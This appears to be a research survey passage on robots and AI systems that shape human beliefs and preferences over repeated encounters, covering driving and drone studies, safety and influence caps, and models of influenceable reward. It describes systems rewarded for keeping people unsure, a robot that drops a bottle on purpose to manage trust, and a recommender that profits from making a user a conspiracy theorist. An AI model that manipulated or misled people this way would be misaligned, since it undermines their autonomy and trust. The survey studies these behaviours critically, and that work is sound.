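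A designer can also fix φ without assuming that the robot will soon know it. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) does this for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person heads for one bottle while the robot has reason to prefer another. The robot keeps a belief about which bottle the person wants and about α, the probability that the person will switch to the robot's choice. Its reward includes a penalty for every step of disagreement. If the person is stubborn, the penalties add up and the robot gives in, but if the person is adaptable, the robot keeps moving toward the better bottle. In an experiment with 51 people, teams performed better with this robot than with one that always followed the person, and people's trust in it remained high.

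### Rewarding the robot for keeping people unsure

The one-step planner in the table treats φ as the person's estimate of what the robot wants. It assumes that the robot will know everything hidden in two steps, so one change of belief is left to plan for. Sagheb and colleagues then add a bonus to the robot's total reward:

total = rewards from the task + λ × entropy(φ at the next step)

Entropy measures uncertainty. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 when they are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The designer chooses λ, which sets how much the robot gains from keeping people unsure.

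This bonus first appeared in work by Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, before the unified framework existed. They split the robot's reward into a task part and a coordination part, such as avoiding collisions, and aim the uncertainty at the second part. The person's belief b about the robot's reward changes by the rule

b′ ∝ b × exp(R_R)

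where R_R is the total the robot's behaviour would earn if that were its true reward. They write that robots "may *mislead* humans" about their objectives in order to keep influencing them.

Suppose the commuter gives an 80% probability to the idea that the car wants to avoid a collision. A car that does want this earns 2 for backing off and 1 for pressing on, and one that doesn't earns the reverse. With λ = 3, a car that really does want to avoid collisions would compare:

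| Car's action | Her belief afterwards | Entropy | Task reward + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back off | 92% | 0.42 | 2 + 1.25 = 3.25 |
| Press on | 60% | 0.97 | 1 + 2.92 = 3.92 |

The bonus makes the car press on when it would otherwise back off. At the next merge, the commuter's belief is 60%. Backing off now brings 4.17 and pressing on brings 3.81, so the car backs off and her belief returns to 80%. The car keeps alternating this way. The commuter in the model stays unsure forever because she considers only what the car wants. A real commuter could notice that the car presses on every other day.

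The bonus is also derived less rigorously than the other two. Looking two steps ahead justifies making a robot account for how people's beliefs will change, but it doesn't imply that the robot should confuse them. That idea depends on a separate hypothesis that people stop giving way to a robot once they can predict it.

### Simulated drivers

The full framework's first test was a simulated highway where the car tried to slow a driver over 100 encounters. At first the driver reacted to the car, but took the lead if the car cut in too often. Compared with a leader-follower car, a car using the full framework let the driver make significantly less progress (t(99) = −10.73, p < 0.001), had fewer collisions (t(99) = −16.01, p < 0.001) and earned more reward.

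The test favoured the full framework because Sagheb and colleagues modelled φ as whether the driver leads or follows, the same thing that changed in the simulated driver. The result shows that a planner can use the right kind of model, but not how well it would do if people changed in a way its designers hadn't anticipated.

A second set of simulations compared the framework with the hidden-strategy method of Parekh and Losey in a chase around a circle, a driving task and a task with a robot arm. Each robot met 50 simulated people 100 times. The full framework influenced these people significantly more often in all three tasks. When people changed the rules behind their choices, the hidden-strategy robot had to learn the new rules from scratch.

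The entropy bonus also did well in simulation. Sagheb and colleagues tested it in 2022 on five kinds of simulated driver, and all five made less progress than against a leader-follower car or the same car with random noise in its actions. But confusion about the car's objectives can't explain all of this. Two of the simulated drivers copied recorded human driving and a third chose the best response to the car's plan, so none of these three kept a belief about its objectives. The bonus may also have led to manoeuvres that happened to block drivers better.

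### Crossing paths with a drone

Eleven people walked back and forth across a room, fetching blocks to build a tower, while a drone tried to cross their path quickly without a collision. Each person encountered a leader-follower drone 25 times and a drone with the entropy bonus 25 times. The leader-follower drone backed away whenever the person came within a set distance. The drone with the entropy bonus switched at random between a shorter and a longer distance.

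The leader-follower drone spent significantly more time in reverse (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001). Sagheb and colleagues take this as evidence that unpredictability made people give way more often. However, time in reverse also depends on the drone's own rule. A drone that waits until someone is very close before backing away will back away less, even if people behave the same. A third drone that always used the shorter distance would have helped to separate the effect of that distance from the effect of unpredictability.

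The study also provides little evidence that the leader-follower drone lost influence over time. It reversed for longer in its last eight encounters than in its first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (t(10) = −1.45, p = 0.09). The drone used the one-step version, so the study tests the entropy bonus and not the full framework.

### Thirty encounters on each road

Twenty college-age people tested the full framework in a driving simulator. After practising for about five minutes on each road, they drove against three controllers: a leader-follower car, the same car with random noise added to its actions, and a car using the full framework with POMCPOW. Each person encountered each controller 30 times on a highway, where it tried to slow them down, and 30 times at an intersection, where it tried to cross first, for a total of 180 encounters in a balanced order.

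| Measure | Highway | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's progress | Lowest with the full framework | Lowest with the full framework |
| Car's reward | Highest with the full framework | Highest with the full framework |
| Collisions | About the same as for the noisy car (p = 0.87) | Fewest with the full framework |

On the highway, the framework slowed people more than random noise did but made them no safer. Sagheb and colleagues suggest that drivers had clearer expectations at the intersection about who goes first, while on the highway they could keep weaving between lanes to get past.

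Participants rated the full framework's car as harder to predict than either of the others, and said they changed their own driving more in response to it. The car had no entropy bonus in this study, so it wasn't explicitly rewarded for being unpredictable. It may have varied its behaviour because its belief about the driver kept changing. But POMCPOW also draws its simulations at random, and with limited computing time it can choose different actions in the same situation. The survey results don't show whether the car's surprising behaviour was planned or a side effect of the solver.

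The noisy car did not match the full framework at keeping people giving way, which suggests that irregularity alone is not enough. But people also found the noisy car easier to predict, so small random movements may not be the kind of unpredictability that matters.

Mun and colleagues tested the role of predictability more directly in simulation by building a car that was assertive but predictable. Simulated drivers made about 1,963 units of progress against it, nearly the same as the 1,958 they made against a predictable, accommodating car. Against an unpredictable car they made only 1,534. Unpredictability appears to have caused the drop, but the simulated drivers were programmed to grow cautious when unsure about the car and aggressive after being sure for a while. The experiment confirms that the planner can exploit drivers who follow these rules, without testing whether people follow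 them. The real drivers in that study trusted the unpredictable car least.

### How much the driving study can show

The main statistical tests compare each controller's average over all encounters. A car that influenced drivers more strongly from the first encounter would also lower their average progress, even if its influence faded just as quickly. Showing that the framework keeps its influence for longer would require comparing how fast drivers' progress rose under each controller. Sagheb and colleagues plot the results by encounter and show sample encounters from the beginning and end. In the final samples, only the car using the full framework still slows the driver or crosses first. This supports their conclusion but is weaker evidence than a test of the trend.

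The tests also treat encounters with the same person as if they were independent. The result for highway progress is F(1, 599) = 97.7, and the 599 comes from 20 people with 30 encounters each. Someone who is timid in one encounter will probably be timid in the next, so 600 encounters contain less information than 600 separate drivers would. If the differences between controllers have a correlation of 0.2 within each person, the 600 are worth only about

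600 / (1 + 29 × 0.2) ≈ 88

independent ones, and the F values shrink by a factor of about seven. The effects on highway progress and on collisions at the intersection would survive this. The effect on progress at the intersection (F = 25.9) would be borderline, and the overall effect on highway collisions (F = 8.6) would disappear. The true correlation could be higher or lower than 0.2. The drone study has the same problem, since its 327 degrees of freedom come from 11 people.

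"Long-term" here covers only a series of encounters, each starting as soon as the last one ended. Like the other simulator sessions, this study can't show whether the influence lasts until the next day.

### What the car's reward encouraged

The cars in these driving experiments earned reward by slowing people down, and the people earned points by going fast, so apart from collisions, one side's gain was the other's loss. The results show that a robot can keep an advantage over people in a conflict, but they are little evidence about robots that share a goal with the people around them.

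The same kind of planner behaves differently with a shared reward. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a robot arm and a person cleared a table together and shared one team reward. The person's trust in the robot was hidden and changed slowly. The robot moved plastic bottles first to build trust and left the wine glass until the person was less likely to intervene.

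When the robot was likely to drop the glass, it sometimes dropped a bottle on purpose first so that an overtrusting person would later take over the glass. Clearing the glass earned 3 points and breaking it lost 9. If the robot would break it 80% of the time, letting it try scored −6.6 on average, compared with 0 if the person took over. Dropping a sealed bottle gave up only one point, so it was worth doing if it made the person about 15 percentage points more likely to take over. This robot also misled people, but it did so to improve a score it shared with them.

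The driving reward also left room for dangerous plans, because it penalized collisions without ruling them out. The car lost 10 points for a collision, but slowing the driver by just 0.1 units of speed throughout a 120-step encounter would earn it 12 points, enough to outweigh a moment of contact. In the score shown to participants, they lost 100 points for a collision, so they had much more to lose from a crash than the car did. Some of the car's influence may have come from this difference. A car that was not allowed to collide at all would have had fewer ways to put pressure on participants.

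## Combining a safety constraint now with effects on people later

A designer who wants to keep the commuter safe and also limit how much the car changes her can write both aims as caps:

maximise the expected total of r_R over all N encounters, such that

- in every encounter, the probability of entering the failure set is at most Δ
- in every encounter, φ is at most a distance D from its baseline value

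The safety cap, Δ, might be 1%. The influence cap, D, depends on how the designer measures φ. Mun and colleagues use a scale from 0, where the driver sees the car as assertive, to 1, where she sees it as defensive. On that scale, a D of 0.2 would keep a commuter whose baseline is 0.5 between 0.3 and 0.7. The car can't observe φ, so the cap would apply to the car's estimate of φ.

This formulation combines two lines of work. The safety cap comes from chance-constrained planning, which *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) applies to problems such as avoiding collisions between aircraft. The influence cap is adapted from *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), which discusses AI systems that change what their users want. None of the robot systems described here has an influence cap, and the planner of Sagheb and colleagues has no safety cap either. Its reward depends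 only on physical states, so a change in φ affects the reward only if the change affects later merges.

Kanwal and Tran compare a person's expected preferences under the AI's policy with those under a baseline policy. They limit both the gap at any moment and the sum of the gaps over time. If a robot moves φ by 0.2 and the effect disappears after two encounters, the sum is 0.4; if it lasts for 20 encounters, the sum is 4. Treating lasting changes more strictly makes sense because, according to Andriella and colleagues, a short interaction with a robot may reduce people's autonomy in potentially reversible ways, while changes from long-term use can go unnoticed until someone relies on the robot too much.

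The limit on the gap controls how far preferences shift, although it is meant to control how fast. A person could move the whole permitted distance in a single step. The comparison also uses averages, which can hide large changes. If a car's driving moves half of all commuters' preferences from 0.5 to 0.1 and the other half's from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is still 0.5 and the gap is zero. The limit should therefore apply to each person separately. Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments, and they leave designers the hard problem of choosing the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline.

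### Caps and penalties

Suppose pushing in gains the car 15 points over waiting but carries a 5% risk of collision. A collision penalty of 10 points lowers the expected score for pushing in by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points, so the car pushes in. A 1% cap on collision risk rules out pushing in, however many points it gains.

A designer could raise the penalty, but this may not lead to the plan they want. Suppose there is a third option, edging in slowly, which gains 2 points at a 1% risk:

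| Plan | Gain | Collision risk | Score with penalty 10 | Score with penalty 250 | Score with penalty 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edge in | 2 | 1% | 1.9 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Push in | 15 | 5% | 14.5 | 2.5 | −5 |

The car pushes in if the penalty is below 300 and waits if it is above 300. No penalty makes it edge in, even though edging in is the best plan under a 1% cap. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien prove in *Position* (2025) that the same thing can happen in a simple continuous problem. In convex problems, where the trade-off between risk and reward has no dips, a suitable penalty exists, but the designer still has to find it.

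Finding a suitable penalty can take a lot of trial and error. It took seven training runs in an example from Ramirez and colleagues, in which a neural network had to work with at least half of its parameters set to zero. Small changes to the penalty can also have large effects. In one simulated task in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 largely ignored the constraint, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward.

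Ramirez and colleagues also worry about accountability. An engineer who lowers the penalty in the table from 400 to 250 may seem to be doing routine tuning, but the car goes from waiting to taking a 5% risk of collision. Raising a cap on collision risk from 1% to 5% has the same effect, but everyone can see that the requirement has changed. Ramirez and colleagues still consider penalties appropriate for things a designer is willing to trade off, such as a smooth ride.

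A penalty can also apply only to the risk above a cap. In the example, the car would edge in if the penalty for each unit of risk above 1% were more than 325 points. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a finite weight can reproduce a cap exactly only for certain kinds of penalty and under further conditions. With smooth penalties, the weight generally has to grow without limit, and large weights can make a system too cautious.

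The cap needs careful wording, because a cap on average risk alone would let the car push in at random one time in five and wait the rest of the time. Its average risk would be 1% and its average gain 3 points, more than it gets by edging in. But the commuter would face a 5% risk whenever the car pushed in.

Moss and colleagues compared the two approaches on the number-line task that Sunberg and Kochenderfer used, in which an agent must stop at zero but can read its position accurately only near 10. One planner received a penalty for failure, which the researchers varied from 10 to 1,000. The other had no penalty but a 1% cap on the probability of failure. The capped planner failed in about 1% of 100 runs and balanced safety and reward better than the penalised planner did at any setting. But with so few runs, its true failure rate could be several times higher.

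A planner that is given a cap on risk may still exceed it. The successful planner adjusted its threshold during the search so that it always had at least one action to choose from. A version that kept the threshold fixed at 1% failed in 66% of runs. Both versions relied on a neural network's estimates of the probability of failure, so the real risk can exceed the cap even when the estimate doesn't.

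### Ten merges under a safety cap

A person's adaptation can change which actions the safety cap allows. In this invented example, the car merges in front of the same driver ten times. Asserting itself carries a 0.4% risk of collision every time. Yielding carries a 0.1% risk at first, but the driver grows bolder each time the car yields, which adds 0.1 percentage points:

| Encounter | Risk if the car always asserts | Risk if the car always yields |
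|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| All ten combined | 3.9% | 5.4% |

Yielding is a quarter as risky as asserting in the first encounter, but it is riskier over all ten. If the risk in each encounter is capped at 0.5%, the car can assert itself every time but can yield only in the first five. The cap doesn't apply to the total risk, which would reach 4.9% if each of the ten encounters had a risk of exactly 0.5%. These totals assume that the risks are independent.

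The car might do better by mixing the two actions. Suppose the driver becomes one step less bold each time the car asserts itself. A car that picks the safer action each morning, and asserts itself if the two are equally safe, yields three times and then alternates. Its total risk is 3.1%. A car that alternates from the start, yielding first, has a total risk of only 2.5% because the driver never gets more than one step bolder. To follow this better plan, the car has to accept a 0.4% risk on the second morning, when yielding would carry a risk of only 0.2%.

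A stricter cap can leave the car with no permitted action. If the cap is 0.3%, the car can never assert itself, and after three mornings of yielding it can't yield either. It is then like a car that hasn't hit anything yet but is too close to brake in time. A planner that checks one encounter at a time would detect this only on the fourth morning. One that plans further ahead could choose another route before then.

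The influence cap can help with this or make it worse. If it lets the driver become at most two steps bolder than her baseline, yielding never carries more than a 0.3% risk. Under the 0.5% safety cap, the car can satisfy both caps by asserting itself whenever yielding would take her past two steps. Under the 0.3% safety cap, it runs out of options a morning earlier, because yielding a third time would break the influence cap.

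The risk from yielding rises tenfold in this example, much more than any increase researchers have measured. In the simulated lane change by Zhang and colleagues, the risk rose by only about a quarter when the driver became aggressive. No one knows how much the two caps affect each other on real roads.

### How BAIT tracks a driver

BAIT, the controller that Mun and colleagues built for repeated merges, comes close to addressing the combined problem. It estimates z and φ, predicts how each possible manoeuvre would change them, and screens out manoeuvres that look too risky. They designed it to solve a problem with earlier methods for long-term influence, which worked by making the car unpredictable and so reduced people's trust in it.

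To estimate z and φ, BAIT uses a particle filter, which represents a belief as a collection of weighted guesses. It keeps 20 guesses at φ, and each of these has its own 50 guesses at z, for 1,000 in total. A guess at z consists of two weights: how much the driver cares right now about making progress and how much about avoiding a collision. At every step, one second apart, the filter does the following:

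1. It shifts each guess at φ slightly at random. Occasionally it replaces one with a completely new value, in case the driver's view has changed suddenly.
2. It moves each guess at z halfway toward a target that depends on φ, and adds some noise. If the driver sees the car as defensive, the target puts more weight on progress; if she sees it as assertive, the target puts more weight on safety.
3. It gives more weight to the guesses at z that best explain her driving over the last five seconds.
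4. It gives more weight to the guesses at φ whose guesses at z did well. When the cars are within 25 metres and the robot is ahead, it also uses the gap between them and how fast the gap is closing.

A filter uses the gap and closing speed to keep a running estimate of whether the driver expects the car to yield. When the car cuts in firmly, the estimate falls, on the assumption that she now expects it not to yield. Each new observation counts for a quarter of the estimate. If the estimate starts at 0.8 and the car cuts in firmly for three seconds, it falls to 0.6, then 0.45, then 0.34. Ten updates replace 94% of the original value.

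The estimate changes very fast for a quantity meant to represent slow adaptation. A merge lasts up to 75 seconds, so the estimate could change almost completely during a single merge. It may be a better description of what the driver expects the car to do next than of what she has learned about it over several weeks.

Splitting the filter into two layers saves computation and reflects the assumption that φ affects driving only through z. If φ's effect is indirect in this way, φ is hard to measure. The gap and closing speed help the filter distinguish a driver who thinks the car is timid from one who is just in a hurry, but only if the filter correctly models how drivers interpret the car's movements.

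### Choosing between influence and trust

BAIT chooses its actions with a method called model predictive path integral control. At each step, it generates 100 random variations on its current plan and simulates each of them five seconds ahead. It then averages them, giving plans with a lower cost S more weight:

weight ∝ exp(−S / λ)

λ sets how strongly the average favours the best plans. The formula leaves out a correction for how the planner generated them. If λ = 1 and two plans have costs of 1 and 3, their weights are 88% and 12%. The car carries out the first action of the averaged plan, then plans again.

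When the cars are close, part of the cost depends on what the driver would come to believe:

belief cost = β × influence cost + (1 − β) × trust cost

The parameter β is 1 for a car that cares only about influence and 0 for one that cares only about trust. Both costs treat φ as the probability the driver gives to the car yielding, and both use the entropy H of that probability, which is highest when she is completely unsure:

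influence cost = 0.8 (1 − H)² + 0.2 φ²

trust cost = 0.9 H² + 0.1 (1 − φ)²

| Driver's belief φ | Entropy H | Influence cost | Trust cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (expects the car to assert itself) | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (unsure) | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 (expects the car to yield) | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

In influence mode, the car tries to keep the driver unsure, with a slight preference for seeming assertive. In trust mode, it tries to be predictable and accommodating. "Trust" here means the driver can tell what the car will do, which is easier to calculate than whether she actually trusts it.

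Mun and colleagues also tested an adaptive version that can switch between the two modes at each merge. It uses influence mode if fewer than 60% of the last five merges succeeded or if its estimate of φ is above 0.7, and trust mode otherwise. But trust mode pushes φ toward 1, so the better it works, the sooner the controller switches to influence mode. The researchers tested only β values of 0 and 1 and left intermediate values to later work.

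### A limit on cost, not on collisions

BAIT checks each plan for risk before averaging. It takes the mean and standard deviation of the plan's task cost, which covers both avoiding collisions and completing the merge, and adds a penalty of one billion if

mean + 1 × standard deviation > 2.5

A plan with a mean cost of 2.0 passes if its standard deviation is 0.4 but fails if it is 0.6. The penalty reduces a failing plan's weight to practically zero as long as other plans pass.

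Mun and colleagues call this a constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. The mean plus one standard deviation equals CVaR only if the cost follows a particular distribution. If it follows a bell curve, the rule limits the average of the worst 38% of outcomes (CVaR at about the 62% level), which is a lenient standard for avoiding crashes. Limiting the average of the worst 5% would require adding about 2.1 standard deviations to the mean, and limiting that of the worst 1% would require about 2.7.

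Collision costs don't usually follow a bell curve, because most outcomes cost nothing and a few cost a lot. Suppose a collision costs 10 and every other outcome costs 0. A plan with a 4% chance of collision has a mean cost of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 1.96. These add up to 2.36, which is within the limit, but the worst 1% of outcomes cost 10 on average. Mun and colleagues don't give the cost that BAIT assigns to a collision, so it isn't clear what probability of collision the limit allows.

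They also don't explain where the standard deviation comes from. To keep computation fast, BAIT predicts a single course for the driver's hidden state under each plan. If the standard deviation only measures how the cost varies over the five seconds, it doesn't account for the driver responding differently than predicted.

*DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) calculates CVaR more directly. For each plan, the controller takes many possible positions of an obstacle and averages the worst ones, so it doesn't need to assume a bell curve. It then adds a safety margin in case the predictions are wrong. If the true positions differ from the predicted ones by 2 centimetres on average, the entire error could fall in the worst 10% of cases and average 20 centimetres there, so one version of the method would add a margin of 20 centimetres.

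The controller had no collisions in 100 simulated runs with a ground vehicle and a collision in one of 100 runs with a small drone. However, the predicted positions don't depend on the plan, so the controller couldn't account for the possibility that a nudge might make the commuter slow down. The researchers chose the size of the prediction error by experiment and don't claim any statistical guarantee.

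The weighting formula gives planners of this kind another weakness. If all 100 plans break BAIT's risk limit, they get the same penalty, which cancels out. For example, two plans with costs of 1 and 3 still get weights of 88% and 12% after the planner adds a billion to both. The car then drives as if it had no risk limit when the situation is most dangerous. Mun and colleagues describe no backup controller for this case.

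Averaging plans can produce an unsafe one even when many of them satisfy the safety constraint. If half merge ahead of the commuter and half merge behind her, the average may put the car right beside her. Checking the averaged plan before carrying it out, for instance with a safety filter, would catch this error.

### Thirty drivers and a test vehicle

The three controllers in the 30-person merging study were BAIT's three modes. Mun and colleagues balanced the order of the modes across participants to offset the effects of practice. The participants rated how far they agreed with statements about each mode on a scale from 1 to 7. The median ratings were:

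| Mode | "I trusted it to behave safely" | Comfortable | Tense or uneasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Influence | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Drivers gave way least in trust mode, and they gained significantly less ground against the adaptive controller than in trust mode (p < 0.01). The adaptive and influence modes did not differ significantly (p = 0.811). Mun and colleagues interpret this as equal effectiveness, but a study of 30 people could have missed a modest difference. In simulation, drivers gained significantly more ground against the adaptive controller than in influence mode.

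People trusted the adaptive controller significantly more than the influence mode (p = 0.0128, with a threshold of 0.0167). This is the main evidence that a car can keep drivers giving way without losing as much of their trust. The loss was still considerable, as the adaptive controller's median trust rating was 3, below the middle of the scale. People also felt less comfortable with it than with the trust mode and found it harder to predict (a median of 4 compared with 6).

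Participants interacted only with versions of BAIT. Mun and colleagues left out the earlier method that rewards a car for keeping people unsure, because it had performed about the same as BAIT's influence mode in simulation. They therefore have no direct evidence that real people trust BAIT more than that method. They also don't report the number of collisions or near misses in each mode, so the study can't show how well the risk limit worked.

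The researchers then put the adaptive controller on a small electric vehicle, a Polaris GEM e2, which merged repeatedly in front of a larger GEM driven by a person. The controller ran in real time, so its calculations are fast enough for a real vehicle. It completed its merges and, over a series of ten, consistently got the driver to yield. A precise satellite positioning system gave the vehicle its location, so the test didn't include the errors that cameras and other sensors make in traffic. The test had no comparison controller and provides little evidence about how drivers in general would respond.

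### Checking the filter against its own assumptions

BAIT can manage its influence only if its estimate of φ is accurate. Mun and colleagues report that the filter was accurate with both simulated and real drivers. Its mean squared error for φ was between 0.02 and 0.05, or a typical error of about 0.14 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of this size could still cause the adaptive controller to treat a driver at 0.55 as one at 0.75 and switch to influence mode.

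The simulation was easier for the filter in one respect, because the simulated driver's belief about the car changed according to the same moving-average formula that the filter uses to interpret the gap and closing speed. It was harder in another, because the driver could suddenly become cautious or aggressive according to rules that the filter didn't have, so the filter had to infer these changes from the driving. The simulation didn't test what happens when people form their beliefs about the car in a different way.

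Nobody could observe real drivers' true z and φ, so the researchers estimated both from the recordings after the study and used these estimates as the correct answers. They looked for values that explained each person's driving, but penalised values of φ that differed from the filter's running estimate of whether the driver expected the car to yield. They similarly penalised values of z that differed from the filter's targets. A low error therefore shows partly that the filter is consistent with its own assumptions. The errors for z were lower for real people than for simulated ones, as one would expect if the correct answers came partly from the filter.

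The predictions of where drivers would go are a more independent test, since the researchers could compare them with recorded positions. Their accuracy was about the same for real drivers as for simulated ones and varied little between modes. However, the study didn't compare them with predictions from a model without φ, so they don't show that φ was useful. Asking drivers after each merge how likely they thought the car was to yield next time would test φ more directly.

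### Adding an influence cap to BAIT

BAIT doesn't limit how far it changes the driver. Its influence and trust costs both give the car an incentive to move φ toward a particular value, and neither cost depends on where φ would have been without the car. If a commuter starts at φ = 0.8, the incentive is to move φ toward 0.5 in influence mode and toward 1 in trust mode. An influence cap of 0.1 would stop both changes before φ reached those values.

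Such a cap would be easy to add to the software. BAIT already predicts φ for each plan, so it could reject plans that take φ too far from a baseline, just as it rejects risky ones. The cap would also share the risk limit's weaknesses, including that the car can ignore the limit when every plan breaks it. Since BAIT plans only five seconds ahead, it could use up the allowance in the first few merges and leave no room to respond later.

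The baseline would also have to stay independent of the car's past influence. If the engineers reset it each morning to the commuter's current φ and allowed a change of 0.02 per merge, the car could shift her φ by 0.4 over 20 mornings without exceeding the cap.

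## Whose preferences should a robot serve if it can change them?

An influence cap limits how much a robot may change a person, but it treats every change the same way. A commuter who grows more patient uses up the allowance as fast as one who grows more frightened. To distinguish between them, engineers would have to score the change itself, but the planners built for repeated encounters score only physical states.

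A planner that tracks the commuter's adaptation state φ, like that of Sagheb and colleagues, can predict how she will change, but the prediction doesn't show whether the change is good. An engineer could give the planner points when she is calm, but would then be deciding what she ought to be like. It seems fairer to score each outcome as the commuter would. However, a month of nudges may change her judgement too. She might at first resent a car that cuts in and later think it normal, and both opinions are hers.

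### A decision process in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, state this problem mathematically. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* (DR-MDP) has five parts:

- S, the set of physical states s
- Θ, the set of cognitive states θ, where θ covers everything in the person that affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions
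- A, the set of actions a that the machine can take
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the next physical and cognitive states are s′ and θ′
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that the person would give to a step while in cognitive state θ

An ordinary decision process has one reward function. Here, a person can score the same step differently in different cognitive states, and the machine's actions affect which state the person is in. The same month of merges could change both the commuter's φ, which describes how she reacts to the car, and her θ, which describes how she judges what happens.

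A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it has the highest expected total when R_θ scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other state:

π*_θ = the π that maximises the expected sum of R_θ(s, a, s′) over all steps

The problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal for every set of preferences θ the person could come to have. Telling a robot to do what the person wants then doesn't determine which plan it should follow, even with perfect information about what they would want in each state.

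A single reward function that treats θ as part of the physical state still needs a rule for whose judgement to use at each step, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity. The most natural rule is to use the person's state at that moment, which can have bad results.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

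| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

In his natural state, Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants the system always to show it. No policy is optimal under both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

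Suppose the designers maximise Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. The first conspiracy theory costs 100 points, and each later one earns 100:

| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always influences Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

For any period longer than two steps, the system does best by making Bob a conspiracy theorist and keeping him one. Bob in his natural state would give all ten steps of this a total score of −1,000.

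One objection is that the scores must be wrong. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist for life, he should score the first step far below −100, and a longer period lower still. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to letting natural Bob choose his score in response to influenced Bob's. Influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and the two would keep adjusting forever.

Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same thing in both states. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a second set of figures. In one state, a person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. In the other, they score more generously, giving 25 and 20. In either state they would rather the machine left them alone. Over ten steps, starting in the first state, leaving them alone earns 50 points, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 0 + 8 × 20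 + 25 = 185. A machine that maximises felt satisfaction therefore does what the person objects to in both states. Someone who cares only about happiness might accept this if the higher scores mean the person is happier. Carroll and colleagues think the machine should respect a preference the person holds in every state.

Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, whose scores are exactly the same as Bob's but whose change many people would welcome. She is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but once energised she wants them, even for times when she'll be tired again. If the right answer is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana, no formula that uses only the scores can get both cases right, so the designer also has to judge which changes are legitimate. Even Diana's case isn't clear-cut, since she may have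 good reason to want an evening on the sofa.

### Serving the preferences a person started with

A system that always follows a person's initial preferences can still end up influencing that person. If Bob is in his natural state when the system first learns his preferences, it leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he then drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system will influence him again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob for his preferences again every month may not help, because the system will have kept him in the state in which he approves of its influence.

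They also illustrate how lock-in might look with a robot, using a game in which a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions carried to the pot and one trip to deliver it on a plate. Both players want a high score, but the person also enjoys some jobs more than others. Doing a job makes them enjoy it more. Suppose the person starts out enjoying only deliveries. A robot that maximises felt enjoyment can gain by blocking the plates until the person gives up and carries onions. The person then comes to enjoy carrying onions, and each soup needs three onions but only one delivery. A robot that serves initial preferences has the opposite incentive. It can gain by keeping the person away from the onions, even when carrying one would raise the score, because a person who tried it might come to like it. Both robots can influence what the person likes just by getting in the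 way, without any persuasion.

Serving someone's initial preferences can even push them away from those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's work of moral philosophy, *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek's one great ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it and score each step of that life at −10. An assistant that serves his initial preferences makes him a poet and keeps him at it, however miserable he is.

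In Parfit's original version, no machine is involved and the poet never gets started. Parfit writes that from the age of 7 to 24 he wanted most of all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to be one. He then lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry. Parfit asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to write poems now, and expects most people to find that hard to believe. If it doesn't, then when someone has a desire can matter, which makes it harder to explain why people must give their future desires as much weight as their present ones.

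Philosophers still disagree about desires like these. In *Past Desires and the Dead*, Luper questions Parfit's argument that people have no reason to fulfil desires they no longer care about. The talk *Past Desires and Well-being* defends a view closer to Parfit's, that fulfilling a desire someone has lost doesn't improve that person's life, even if the desire was never conditional on the person continuing to have it.

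Parfit treats values differently from simple desires. A young man who loves risk may foresee that in twenty years he will value security and status. Parfit argues that he can't rationally give those future values equal weight if he now thinks them worthless, and that he has to act on what he now believes is worth wanting. This argument helps a person deciding about their own life, because they always have a present point of view. A robot planning a month of someone's care has to serve the different points of view that person may hold over the month, and its plan affects which ones they will hold.

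### Eight objectives compared

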